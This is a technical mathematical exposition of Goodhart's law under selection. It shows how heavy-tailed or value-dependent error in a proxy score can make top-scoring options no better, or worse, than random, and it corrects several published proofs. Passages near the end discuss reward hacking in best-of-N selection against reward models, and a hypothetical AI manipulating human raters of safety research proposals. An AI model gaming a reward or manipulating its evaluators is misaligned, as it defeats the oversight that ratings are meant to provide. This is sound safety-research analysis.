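If Q were 1 everywhere, the right-hand side would be E[V]. The proof shows that replacing Q with 1 changes neither integral in the limit.

The proof uses a distance h that grows with t, but so slowly that the tail of X is almost flat between t − h and t + h. That is, Pr(X > t − h) / Pr(X > t) → 1 as t grows, and the same holds with t + h in place of t − h. Such an h exists for every subexponential distribution. For the Pareto with tail index 3, h = √t works. At t = 10,000, an option worth 100 is then only 3% more likely to pass than an option worth zero. For an exponential error with rate λ, Q(v) is e^(λv) at every threshold, so the tail never flattens and the proof does not apply.

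The distance h divides the possible true values into four regions.

**Very bad options (v ≤ −h)** are less likely to pass than an option worth zero, so Q lies between 0 and 1. Replacing Q with 1 changes the numerator by at most the integral of |v|·f(v) below −h. Since V has a finite mean, this integral goes to zero as h grows.

**Ordinary options, −h < v < h.** As t grows, Q approaches 1 throughout this region, and the region comes to contain nearly all options. Selection barely changes their relative frequencies.

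**Options that need little or no help, v > t − h.** These are the options that selection should find, and the proof has to show that there are too few of them. Let

G(z) = ∫ v·f(v) dv over v > z,

which equals z·Pr(V > z) + ∫ Pr(V > v) dv over the same range. By the third condition, Pr(V > v) is eventually smaller than v^(−p)·Pr(X > v). Hence z·Pr(V > z) is at most z^(1−p)·Pr(X > z), and the remaining integral is at most z^(1−p)·Pr(X > z)/(p − 1). Since p exceeds 1, both are negligible compared with Pr(X > z), so G(z)/Pr(X > z) → 0. In this region Q is at most 1/Pr(X > t). The region therefore contributes at most G(t − h)/Pr(X > t) to the numerator, and this goes to zero because the tail of X is flat between t − h and t.

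**Two medium parts, h ≤ v ≤ t − h.** An option in this region passes only if its error also exceeds h, so value and error share the score. We compare the value with X′, an independent copy of the error. For every z above h, G(z) is at most r·Pr(X′ > z), where r goes to zero as h grows. The region's contribution to the numerator is then at most

r · Pr(X + X′ > t, X > h, X′ > h) / Pr(X > t).

The remaining fraction also goes to zero because X is subexponential, which means that the chance that X + X′ exceeds t is about 2·Pr(X > t) for large t. Cases in which one of the two draws is below h already account for all of that chance to leading order, so two medium draws contribute almost nothing.

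The same bounds apply to the denominator, because f(v) is smaller than v·f(v) above h, where v is greater than 1. The numerator therefore tends to E[V] and the denominator to 1.

The published proof has a gap in the region where both parts are medium. It replaces v with its upper bound t and then treats t·Pr(V > z)/Pr(X > z) as bounded for every z above h. The assumptions bound this ratio only when z is of the same order as t, but h is far smaller than t. Keeping v inside the integral, as above, fixes this step. It also shows that G(t)/Pr(X > t) → 0 is enough, which is slightly weaker than the theorem's third condition.

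### Good or bad, with Student-t error

The theorem gives the limit but not the path to it. The even-odds example from the previous section shows the whole path. The true value V is again 1 for a good option and 0 for a bad one, with equal probability, but the error now follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. This is a bell-shaped distribution whose density is proportional to (1 + x²/3)^(−2), so its tails fall like those of a Pareto with tail index 3. The odds that an option with score s is good are

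[(3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 1)²)]².

| Score | Gaussian error, variance 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.3 | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

With Student-t error, the chance that the option is good peaks near 76% at a score of 2.3. To get that score, a good option needs an error of 1.3 and a bad one needs an error of 2.3. The log density of an error x falls at a rate of 4x/(3 + x²), which increases until x is about 1.7 and then decreases. At a score of 2.3, the rate is the same for both errors. At higher scores, the rate is lower for the bad option's larger error, so the chance that the option is good falls.

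At a high score s, the chance that the option is good exceeds one half by about 1/s. This is a special case of a result by Gui and colleagues. They prove that when value V is bounded and error follows a power law with tail index a, the expected value at a high score s exceeds the average by about (a + 1)·var(V)/s. Bayesian statisticians call this behaviour outlier rejection. Someone who believes an instrument has heavy-tailed errors will largely ignore an absurd reading and keep their original estimate.

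The limit is the same for a more accurate score. If the errors are five times smaller, the chance of a good option rises to 99% at a score of 1.1, but it falls back to 60% at a score of 10 and to 51% at 100, just as with the larger errors. Greater accuracy does make such high scores rarer. With a tail index of 3, shrinking the errors by a factor of five makes errors of a given large size 125 times rarer.

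Only some of the errors need to be heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues prove that expected true value still returns to the average at extreme scores when most errors are Gaussian and an arbitrarily small share follow a power law, independently of true value. Nearly all extreme scores then come from the power-law errors.

Simulations show the rise and fall at realistic sample sizes. In the best-of-N experiment where Gaussian error gave a steady rise, Kwa and colleagues also tested log-normal errors and Student-t errors with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. They combined each with Gaussian values and with Student-t values with 10 degrees of freedom. In five of the six combinations, the selected option's value rose at first, then began to decline once there were 100 to 1,000 options to choose from. In the sixth, with 5 degrees of freedom for the error and 10 for the value, it peaked near the end of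 the tested range. When the error followed a Lévy distribution, a power law with tail index 1/2 and infinite mean, the selected option's value never rose significantly above the average.

In simulations with bounded value, Gui and colleagues found a statistically supported decline in the selected value within 512 options for Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 degrees of freedom, at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the selected value was still rising at 512 options. In theory it should eventually return to the average there too, but the error is nearly Gaussian over the range covered by 512 draws, so the decline would appear only with far more options.

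### Why correlation turns negative among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied the case where true value is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. They proved that score and value become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, which they call a "strong" Goodhart effect.

The reason lies in how far options overshoot the threshold. A Pareto error with tail index a that exceeds x does so by x/(a − 1) on average, so larger errors overshoot by more. An option of true value v passes a high threshold t only if its error exceeds t − v. Its average score, given that it passes, is therefore

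t + (t − v)/(a − 1),

which falls as v rises. Better options need less error to pass, and having less error, they overshoot by less. For exponential error, the overshoot is the same whatever the true value, which is why the correlation was exactly zero in that case. For Gaussian error, the overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so better options overshoot by more and the correlation stays positive.

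For example, suppose the error has a Pareto distribution with tail index 3 and minimum 0.1. Its standard deviation is 0.087, less than a third of that of the true value V, so the score is accurate for most options.

| Options kept | Threshold | Average true value | Correlation of score and value among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Top 15% | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 | −0.29 |
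| Top 5% | 1.10 | 0.92 | −0.30 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.11 |
| Top 1 in 850,000 | 10 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

For any threshold t of at least 1.1, the average true value is exactly t/(2t − 1), whatever the minimum error. A smaller minimum error only makes scores that high rarer.

The correlation eventually returns to zero because the true values in the slice return to their usual distribution while the spread of scores keeps growing. For a tail index a above 2, the correlation approaches zero like −√((a − 2)/(12a))/t.

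El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a negative correlation as a sign that further selection does harm. In the table, the correlation turns negative somewhat before that point. It is already negative at a threshold of 1, yet raising the threshold to 1.07 still improves the average true value. This happens because a few huge scores from options with ordinary values dominate the correlation, while most of the options near the threshold still rank in roughly the right order. A slice with a negative correlation can also still be better than a random sample, since every slice in the table has an average true value above 0.5.

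Among options that pass a high threshold, the correlation between true value and score can be strongly negative even when errors are tiny. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider the threshold at which even a perfect option needs more than the minimum error to pass, and shrink the errors toward zero. If the tail index a is above 3, the correlation among the passing options approaches −1/(a − 1), which is about −1/2 when a is close to 3. The slice of options that pass shrinks in proportion to the errors, but within it higher scores still tend to go with lower true values.

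### Log-normal error and the double descent

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations for log-normal error and uniform true value suggested a "double descent", in which expected value rises, falls, and then rises again to a higher level than before. They warned that the calculations might be unreliable and that the pattern might not hold for smaller errors, and they left a proof as an open question.

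Gui and colleagues' result for bounded values implies that, in the limit, expected value must return to the average, here 0.5, because the hazard slope of a log-normal error goes to zero. If expected value rose a second time, it would have to fall again.

Their covariance identity also makes the second rise doubtful. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's settings, the logarithm of the error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the hazard slope rises until the error reaches about 2.57 and then falls. Expected value at a given score therefore cannot fall while the score is below 2.57, and it cannot rise once the score is above 3.57, because the slope then falls over the whole range of errors that could explain the score. A fall followed by a larger rise would have to fit between those two scores, but approximating the integral there gives a single peak of about 0.85, near a score of 3.3.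 The second rise is therefore probably a numerical error.

In this case, no search will reach scores high enough to bring the expected value close to its limit of 0.5. Only about one option in 10²⁰ scores above 10, and the expected value there is still about 0.78. A log-normal error with a small spread on the log scale is formally heavy-tailed, but in practice the expected value of the selected option levels off near its peak as selection gets stronger. With a standard deviation of 1 or 2 on the log scale, large errors are common enough for the fall in expected value to matter.

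### When true value is heavy-tailed too

Some options may be worth thousands of times more than the typical one, as with research projects or start-up companies. If value is heavy-tailed, extreme scores can come from extreme value, and whether the top-scoring option is good depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail.

Suppose that for large x

Pr(V > x) ≈ A·x^(−b) and Pr(X > x) ≈ B·x^(−a),

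so that b is the tail index of value and a that of error, with b > 1 so that V has a finite mean. By the principle of one large part, an option above a high threshold t almost always got there in one of two ways. Either its value alone exceeds t, which happens with probability of about A·t^(−b), or its error alone does, with probability of about B·t^(−a). We can call the options in the former group finds and those in the latter flukes. The finds have an average true value of t·b/(b − 1). The flukes are ordinary options with an average true value of E[V]. Weighting the two groups by their probabilities gives

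E[V | U > t] ≈ [A·t^(−b) · t·b/(b − 1) + B·t^(−a) · E[V]] / [A·t^(−b) + B·t^(−a)].

**When the error has the lighter tail (a > b)**, flukes become negligible and expected value grows in proportion to the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and value within the slice then goes to 1, so the score becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. In the Gaussian case, value also kept rising, but the correlation went to zero.

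When the tail indices are equal (a = b), the share of finds tends to A/(A + B), so it depends on how large the errors are relative to the values. If the errors have the same distribution as the values, half of the top scorers are finds. If the errors are half as large and the tail index is 3, B is an eighth of A and 89% of the top scorers are finds. In both cases, expected value grows in proportion to t.

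**Heavier error, a < b.** Finds become a vanishing share of the top scorers, roughly (A/B)·t^(−(b−a)). But each find is worth more as t rises, and the product of the two decides what happens to the mean:

E[V | U > t] ≈ E[V] + (A/B) · b/(b − 1) · t^(1−(b−a)).

If the gap b − a is below 1, the exponent is positive and expected value grows without limit. If the gap is exactly 1, expected value settles at a constant above the average. If the gap exceeds 1, the extra term disappears and expected value returns to the average. For power laws, Kwa and colleagues' third condition also requires a gap above 1, so their theorem covers every power-law case in which expected value returns to the average.

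When the error's tail index is below that of the true value by less than 1, harder selection raises the average true value of the selected options but makes finds, the options that score high because their true value is high, rarer. Suppose the true value V is Pareto with tail index 3.5 and the error X is Pareto with tail index 3, both with minimum 1, so that an average option is worth 1.4. Among options scoring above 100, about 9% are finds and the average true value is about 14. Among those scoring above 10,000, only 1% are finds, but the average is about 140. Anyone who picks a single option at the higher threshold will almost certainly get an ordinary one, while a fund that makes thousands of such picks will do very well, because the occasional find is worth 14,000 on average. Whether harder selection helps therefore depends on whether one cares about the typical pick or the total.

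### The sign of the correlation between two power laws

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach a more pessimistic result for heavier-tailed error. For tail indices above 2 and a gap between 0 and 2, they give a formula in which the correlation within the top slice is −C times positive factors, and they state that C is always positive. The correlation would then be negative as soon as the error has the heavier tail. But C has the same sign as

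a/(a − 1) · b/(b − 1) − b/(b − 2),

and multiplying out shows that this is positive only if b − a > 1. For a gap between 0 and 1, C is negative, so the correlation is positive.

We can check this against the two groups. Finds score t·b/(b − 1) on average and flukes score t·a/(a − 1), which is higher because the error has the heavier tail. The difference between the groups pushes the correlation down, since the worse options have the higher scores. Among the finds, however, value and score rise together, which pushes it up. The two effects add up to a covariance of about

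q·t² · [b/(b − 2) − a/(a − 1) · b/(b − 1)],

where q is the share of finds. The bracket changes sign at a gap of exactly 1, the same point at which expected value stops growing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own intermediate formula for expected value also diverges for gaps below 1, so the mistake is confined to the sign of C and the conclusion they draw from it.

| Tail index of value minus tail index of error | Typical top scorer | Limit of expected value | Correlation within the top slice |
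|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | find | infinite | goes to 1 |
| 0 | find or fluke, depending on scale | infinite | stays positive |
| Between 0 and 1 | fluke | infinite | goes to 0 from above |
| Above 1 | fluke | average | goes to 0 from below |

The example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot has indices of 6 for value and 2.5 for error. The gap is 3.5, so the example is catastrophic on either account.

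### How much relative scale matters

Between power laws, scale affects the outcome only when the tail indices are equal or the gap between them is exactly 1. For heavy tails that fall faster than a power law, scale can decide the outcome. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes a picture in which a given amount of selection raises value only half as much as error, and expected value gains nothing in the limit. That is correct for tails that fall like e^(−√x), because halving the scale of such a distribution makes its tail lighter by more than any power of t. It would be wrong for power laws with equal indices, where expected value grows without limit. With a tail index of 3 and values half as large as the errors, one in nine of the top scorers still gets there through high value.

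Log-normal distributions lie in between. Suppose value and error are both log-normal with the same standard deviation σ on the log scale, and the median error is e^d times the median value, where d is positive. The ratio of their tails then falls like t^(−d/σ²), so d/σ² takes the place of the gap. With σ = 1, expected value returns to the average if the median error is more than e (about 2.7) times the median value. If this ratio is between 1 and 2.7, the top scorers are still mostly flukes, but their expected value grows without limit. With σ = 2, the boundary is e⁴, or about 55.

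The essay applies its result to a plan for using AI in safety research, in which a model generates many research proposals and people keep the ones they rate highest. If the quality of proposals is light-tailed, the raters' errors must not be heavy-tailed. If quality is heavy-tailed, the errors must not be much heavier-tailed than quality. Nobody knows which is true of research proposals, so the essay recommends aiming for light-tailed rating errors, which are safe in both cases as long as error is independent of quality.

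## Error that depends on true value

Independent error can make selection useless, but not worse than picking at random. This guarantee no longer holds when the error's average, spread or tail heaviness varies with the true value. Selecting more strictly on score can then favour the worst options, even if every error has a light tail and averages zero at each true value. Dependence can also help, because large errors do little harm if they occur mainly among good options.

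### What independence guarantees

Let q(v) be the probability that an option of true value v passes the threshold t. The selected value is the average of V weighted by q(V), so

E[V | U > t] − E[V] = Cov(V, q(V)) / Pr(U > t).

This identity holds whether or not the error is independent of true value. Selection beats a random pick if better options tend to pass more often, and does worse if they tend to pass less often.

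When error is independent of true value, q(v) never falls as v rises, as shown earlier, so the covariance of V and q(V) is never negative. For best-of-N, q(v) is instead the probability that an option of value v outscores N − 1 other options drawn at random, and the gain over a random pick is N·Cov(V, q(V)).

The guarantee still holds when the error depends on true value, as long as better options are at least as likely as worse ones to exceed any given score. Many kinds of dependence meet this condition.

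If the top-scoring option is worse on average than a randomly chosen one, the error must depend on true value, however the scores are rescaled. Gui and colleagues found this pattern in several reward models, whose top-scoring programs were correct less often than random ones.

A decline that stays above the average is harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under optimization, but Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that appeared to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that true value grows without limit when error is light-tailed and independent, so they attribute the decline to error that depends on true value. They suggest that answers with high error may have features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might have revealed heavy tails, or that the reward models in the two studies had different kinds of error. The error could also be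 independent and light-tailed but not log-concave, like the mixture of accurate and inaccurate scores described earlier. Such error can cause a temporary decline.

### Correlated Gaussians

The simplest form of dependence is a correlation between two Gaussians. Let V and X be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The covariance of V with the score is a + c and the variance of the score is a + b + 2c, so

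E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When c = 0, this is the formula for independent Gaussians. The slope is negative when c < −a. The average error at true value v is (c/a)·v, so in this case each extra unit of value lowers the average error by more than one unit, and better options score lower on average.

Suppose true value has variance a = 1, error has variance b = 4, and their covariance is c = −1.5. The slope of expected true value against score is then −0.5/2 = −0.25. The best-scoring of 10 options has an average true value of −0.54, and the best-scoring of 1,000 has an average of −1.15, compared with zero for a random pick. The tails of true value and error are both as light as in the independent Gaussian case, where the average true value of the selected option rises without limit as the number of options grows.

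Majka and El-Mhamdi reach the more reassuring conclusion that when value and error are both light-tailed, dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect, because expected value still goes to infinity. However, their lemma assumes that the variance of V (a) exceeds that of X (b). This rules out a negative slope, because the size of the covariance (c) is at most √(ab), which is less than a when b < a. Their appendix restates the formula without this assumption, and there expected value goes to minus infinity if c < −a and stays at the average if c = −a.

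They also conclude that a negative covariance raises expected value and a positive one lowers it. This is true at a fixed score when a > b, but it can be false for the top scorer among a fixed number of options. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, changing the covariance from 0 to −0.25 raises the expected value at a score of u from 0.8u to u. It also narrows the spread of the scores, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 2.81 instead of 3.62. As a result, the winner's expected value falls from 2.90 to 2.81. Changing the covariance from 0 to +0.25 instead raises the winner's expected value to 3.06.

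A harmful Gaussian correlation between error and true value is fairly easy to detect. Expected true value changes with score at the same slope everywhere, so if the slope is negative, selection does harm even with only two options. In the example with slope −0.25, the score orders only about 38% of random pairs correctly. Because the slope is constant, joint Gaussians cannot explain a selected value that rises at first and then falls as options are added.

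### When the spread of the error varies

An error can average zero at every true value and still be more variable for some options than for others. Suppose V is 1 for a good option and 0 for a bad one, with even odds, and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₁ for good options and σ₀ for bad ones. The log-odds that an option with score s is good are

s²/(2σ₀²) − (s − 1)²/(2σ₁²) + ln(σ₀/σ₁).

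If the two spreads are equal, the s² terms cancel and the log-odds rise linearly with s. Otherwise the s² terms eventually dominate, and an extreme score is more likely to have come from the group with the more variable error.

| Score | Both spreads 1 | Bad options 2, good options 1 | Good options 2, bad options 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% good | 69% good | 45% good |
| 2 | 82% | 67% | 77% |
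| 3 | 92% | 45% | 96% |
| 4 | 97% | 14% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 99% | 1.5% | 99.99% |

In the middle column, a bad option needs an error of 5 to score 5, which is 2.5 standard deviations of its error. A good option needs an error of only 4, but that is 4 standard deviations of its error. Half of the top 16% of options, those scoring above 2, are good, the same share as in a random sample. A quarter of the top 4.5% are good, and only about 6% of the top 1.2% are.

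Gui and colleagues prove the general result, which they call "scale beats shift". Let the true value V lie in a bounded range, and let the error at V = v be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). Suppose σ is continuous and has a unique maximum at v\*, and that options arbitrarily close to v\* occur with positive probability. Then the expected true value at a given score tends to v\* as the score rises, and so does the true value of the option that best-of-N selects as N grows.

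To see why, we expand the log-density of the error that an option of value v needs to reach a score s. Up to a constant, it is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

The spread affects the s² term, while the value itself first matters in the s term. At a high score s, the probability of options whose spread is at least η below the maximum, relative to those whose spread is within η/2 of it, is at most exp(−k·s² + O(s)) for some positive k. This bound goes to zero as s grows. Because η can be arbitrarily small, the probability concentrates on options whose spread is close to the maximum. Only values near v\* have such spreads, so the expected value tends to v\*.

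The top-scoring option comes from the range of true values where the error varies most. It is therefore one of the best options if the error's spread is largest at the highest true values, one of the worst if the spread is largest at the lowest, and mediocre if the spread is largest in the middle.

Gui and colleagues simulated errors whose spread rose with the true value V and errors whose spread fell with it. V was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, and the spread changed by a factor of 7.4 across that range. They scaled the errors to give six correlations between score and value, from 0.5 to 0.95. When the spread rose with value, the selected option's value was highest at the largest search, 512 options, at every correlation. When the spread fell with value, at the four lowest correlations the selected option's value rose and then declined as the search grew. The largest decline was 1.94.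 Since no option is worth more than 1.73, the selected option's value in that case must have ended below zero, the average of V.

At a correlation of 0.8, the score ordered 83% of random pairs correctly, but the value of the selected option still fell by 0.60 from its peak. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, that value did not fall as the number of options grew to 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually approach the minimum.

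A limit of this kind can be too remote to matter in practice. Suppose a company's forecasts have proportional errors, so that U = V(1 + ε), where ε is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5. If projects range from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2, the spread is largest for the worst losses, and by the theorem, extreme forecasts eventually come from those projects. But a project worth −3 gets a high forecast only if its error is large enough to reverse the sign. It becomes about as likely to get a given high forecast as a project worth 2 only when that forecast is around 12, which no realistic search would reach because both projects would need an ε ten standard deviations from zero.

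### Right answers against wrong ones

If a problem has a definite answer, one can describe the score directly, without splitting it into value and error. Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one.

Let a share p of answers be right. Right answers have Gaussian scores with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Among N answers, the two highest scores are roughly

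μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln N) and μ₀ + σ₀√(2 ln N).

The share p matters little when N is large, because it only adds a constant to ln N. If σ₀ > σ₁, the second expression eventually exceeds the first as N grows, and the gap keeps widening, however far μ₁ is above μ₀. The random variation in each maximum also shrinks, so the winner is almost certain to be wrong when N is large enough. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins.

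The effect of the second option depends on something else. Let r be the probability that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. With two options, the success rate is p² + 2p(1 − p)r, which exceeds the success rate with one option by

p(1 − p)(2r − 1).

Going from one option to two therefore helps exactly when r is above one half. For Gaussian scores, this means right answers have a higher mean than wrong ones. Yano and colleagues combine this first step with the limit to get four phases.

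| Scores of right answers, compared with wrong ones | From one option to two | Limit of success rate | As N grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, larger spread | rises | 1 | rises throughout |
| Lower mean, larger spread | falls | 1 | falls, then rises |
| Higher mean, smaller spread | rises | 0 | rises, then falls |
| Lower mean, smaller spread | falls | 0 | falls throughout |

They call the third phase reward hacking. In their measurements, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers often had the larger variance, as this phase requires. The number of options at which the decline begins depends on the gap between the means relative to the gap between the spreads.

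The last column is exact for Gaussian scores, although Yano and colleagues describe it as typical behaviour. With such scores, the log-odds that an answer is right are a quadratic function of its score, so they change direction only once. Gui and colleagues prove that a best-of-N curve cannot change direction more often than expected value does as the score rises. The success rate therefore has at most one turning point, and the first step and the limit determine whether it has one. Scores with more complicated distributions could produce several turns.

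For any pair of score distributions, the limit of the success rate depends on the ratio of the density for right answers to the density for wrong answers at high scores. The success rate goes to 0 if this ratio goes to 0, goes to 1 if the ratio grows without bound, and levels off between 0 and 1 if the ratio approaches a positive constant. According to Gui and colleagues, the heavier tail decides the outcome. If the tails are equally heavy, the larger scale decides it, and the difference in value matters only if the scales are also equal.

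Heavy-tailed errors can help selection when right answers have larger errors than wrong ones. Suppose half of all answers are right, and errors follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 3. If the errors are independent of whether an answer is right, the success rate approaches 50% as the top score becomes more extreme. If right answers have errors twice as large, a given extreme score is 2³ = 8 times as likely to come from a right answer, and the success rate approaches 8/9, or 89%. If wrong answers have errors twice as large, it approaches 11%.

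### An unbiased error with a noisy band

Kwa and colleagues use an example to show that zero-mean, light-tailed error is not enough for expected true value to grow without limit. True value V is a standard Gaussian. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. They state that expected true value tends to 0 as selection for high scores gets stronger, but the limit is 1.

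An option's score can exceed a high threshold because its true value is that high, or because it is in the noisy band and has a large error. As the threshold rises, the second case soon becomes the more common one, since the errors have twice the standard deviation of the values. At a threshold of 6, about 1 option in 800 passes because of its error, and only 1 in a billion because of its value.

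Within the noisy band, every option has the same spread of error, so spread no longer favours any of them and value decides. At a score s, the density of V is proportional to

exp(s·v/4 − 5v²/8), for v between −1 and 1.

As s grows, the first term concentrates the distribution at the top of the band, where v = 1. So the gain from selection is bounded, as Kwa and colleagues wanted to show, but it does not disappear.

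Expected value approaches its limit unevenly. It is about 0.88 at a score of 2, where many options are still accurately scored. It falls to about 0.29 near a score of 4, as options from the noisy band replace them, and then climbs to 0.56 at a score of 10 and 0.77 at 20. Only about one option in two million scores above 10, so a realistic search would reach the scores where expected value falls but little of the range where it recovers.

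The limit would be 0 only if the error varied most at a true value of 0. If the noisy band ran from −3 to −2, the limit would be −2, and picking the top-scoring option would do worse than picking at random.

### How bad unbiased error can be

If true value has no lower limit, the true value of the selected option can fall without limit even when the error averages zero at every true value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in which very bad options have large errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative.

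In a simple version, the true value V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is zero when V is positive. When V is negative, the error is either +V² or −V², each with probability one half. An option worth −3 then scores either 6 or −12, which average to its true value of −3.

| Options kept | Threshold | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0 |
| Top 19% | 1 | 1.02 |
| Top 3.4% | 2 | 0.79 |
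| Top 0.67% | 3 | −1.45 |
| Top 0.07% | 6 | −3.28 |

A moderate threshold works well, since most of the options that pass are good and accurately scored. Once the threshold reaches 6, nearly all the options that pass are worth less than −3, because options that score 6 on value alone are far rarer. This happens even though the error at any given true value takes only two values and so has no tail. Across all options the error is also light-tailed, because the tail of a squared Gaussian shrinks exponentially.

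The variance of the error in this example grows rapidly as options get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a fixed variance does not prevent the same outcome. In their construction, −V is exponential with mean 1, so every option has a negative value. For each true value v, the error is a fixed negative number half the time and otherwise follows a power law. They adjust both parts so that the error has mean zero and the same variance at every v. The tail index is

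3 + 1/(1 − v),

which is 4 for the best options and approaches 3 as options get worse.

At a high threshold t, the probability that an option of value v passes is roughly proportional to

t^(−3) · exp(−ln t/(1 − v)).

Very bad options are rare, with a frequency proportional to e^v, but each is more likely to pass. Multiplying the frequency by the probability of passing and finding the peak gives the most common true value among the options that pass, which is about 1 − √(ln t). This value goes to minus infinity as t rises, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected true value does too.

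The fall is extremely slow. The most common true value is 0 before selection, about −1.6 among options that pass a threshold of 1,000, and about −2.7 among those that pass a threshold of a million. If the error variance is 1, fewer than one option in 100 billion passes a threshold of 1,000. The construction shows that knowing the mean and variance of the error at every true value does not rule out unlimited harm, but an optimizer with a realistic number of options would encounter only mild harm.

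### A lighter tail with a faster fall

When error is independent, a lighter tail generally makes selection safer. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which a lighter tail makes true value fall faster as the threshold rises. V is exponential with mean 1, so the worst possible option is worth 0. The error is always at least η, and for an option of true value v,

Pr(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v·[(x/η)^a − 1]) for x above η.

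Large errors are very unlikely for valuable options, but nearly worthless options can easily have enormous ones. Averaging over all true values gives Pr(X > x) = (η/x)^a, a Pareto distribution with tail index a.

Among options whose error exceeds x, the density of V is proportional to exp(−v·(x/η)^a), so their average true value is (η/x)^a. At high thresholds nearly all of the score is error, and therefore

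E[V | U > t] ≈ (η/t)^a.

Selection drives expected true value to zero, its minimum. With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the average true value is about 0.01 for a tail index of 2 and 0.001 for a tail index of 3. The average is lower for the lighter tail because a large error is stronger evidence that the option is worthless under a lighter tail.

However, the comparison depends on holding the threshold fixed. The share of options that pass is also about (η/t)^a, so 1% of options pass a threshold of 10 in the first case and only 0.1% in the second. If an optimizer instead keeps a fixed share of options, it does almost equally badly whatever the tail index. The top 1% have an average true value of about 0.01 with either index, and the top 0.1% have an average of about 0.001.

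## Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects

Error commonly depends on true value when a model learns its scores from one kind of option and selection then finds options of another kind. In a 2017 classification of Goodhart effects, Scott Garrabrant separated this problem, the extremal effect, from the regressional effect, which comes from plain noise. Manheim and Garrabrant later expanded and formalized the classification. These two effects require only selection. The classification also includes causal effects, which require someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial effects, which require another agent with different goals.

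### Noise and unfamiliar options

Regressional effects come from noise in the score. Suppose a company ranks a hundred sites for a wind turbine by one day's wind reading at each. The site with the highest reading is probably windier than most, but it was probably also measured on an unusually windy day, so the reading is likely to overstate its usual wind speed. Averaging readings from more days would shrink the overestimate.

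Extremal effects come from options unlike those used to learn how score relates to value. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that may read too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, which changes the relation between measured speed and wind damage at the top of the scale. More readings would not help, because every reading in such wind would be too low.

They distinguish two ways for this to happen. In model insufficiency, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the simplified model works only for ordinary options. For example, a straight line fitted to a slightly curved relation omits terms that become large at the extremes. In a change of regime, a different process takes over beyond some boundary, as when the relation between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

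Their formula for a change of regime describes a fairly mild case. Value equals the score plus a constant that changes at a boundary. If the constant drops by 5, options just past the boundary are 5 worse than options just before it. But value still rises one for one with the score, so any option that scores more than 5 above the boundary is better than everything below it. Lasting harm requires the relation between score and value to weaken or reverse beyond the boundary.

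The two definitions overlap. Heavy-tailed independent error is noise, but it also makes a relation that holds at ordinary scores disappear at extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the effects often occur together. When a score depends partly on something unrelated to the goal, they call the effect regressional if that influence has the distribution assumed for the error, and model insufficiency, a kind of extremal effect, if it does not. By that rule, an error tail that is heavier than expected counts as extremal.

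*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to including the regressional effect under Goodhart's law, because it does not seem to be what the original law was about and any definition that included it would be very broad. The Gaussian case supports this objection, because expected value is the same fraction of the score at every score, so no relationship breaks down.

*Constructing Goodhart* looks for a model in which optimizing something close to the true objective gives worse results than not optimizing. It finds one surprisingly hard to construct, because optimizing a merely noisy version of the objective usually still helps on average. With independent error, such a model is impossible, as shown earlier. The claim in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that the regressional effect is unavoidable under unconstrained optimization is therefore true of the overestimate but not of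 any loss in true value.

### The objection that error is not noise

The theorems about independent error describe the regressional effect, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states explicitly. In a review posted with the essay, a reviewer welcomes the mathematics but argues that the regressional effect is the wrong case to study. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a score that tracks value in the domain that led someone to choose it may be unrelated to value elsewhere, or even inversely related to it.

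The reviewer gives two examples. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but in a world with far more lifeless replicas of people than actual people, the number of smiles is no guide to happiness. Similarly, an expert who reads a proposal for AI safety research ordinarily judges it well, but that no longer holds if the proposal contains superhumanly skilled manipulation. The reviewer does not expect the effect of such manipulation "to behave like independent random noise at all".

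The essay concedes much of this. It says that independence fails in reality, partly because complicated plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. It adds that dependence can help, since some very good plans are easy to evaluate, such as those that come with a formal proof. It also allows that splitting the score into value plus error may be unnatural, and that there may simply be pairs of scores and values. It therefore advises aiming for light-tailed rating errors unless there is a reason to think that training on ratings differs from selecting on them, or an argument that the dependence is favourable.

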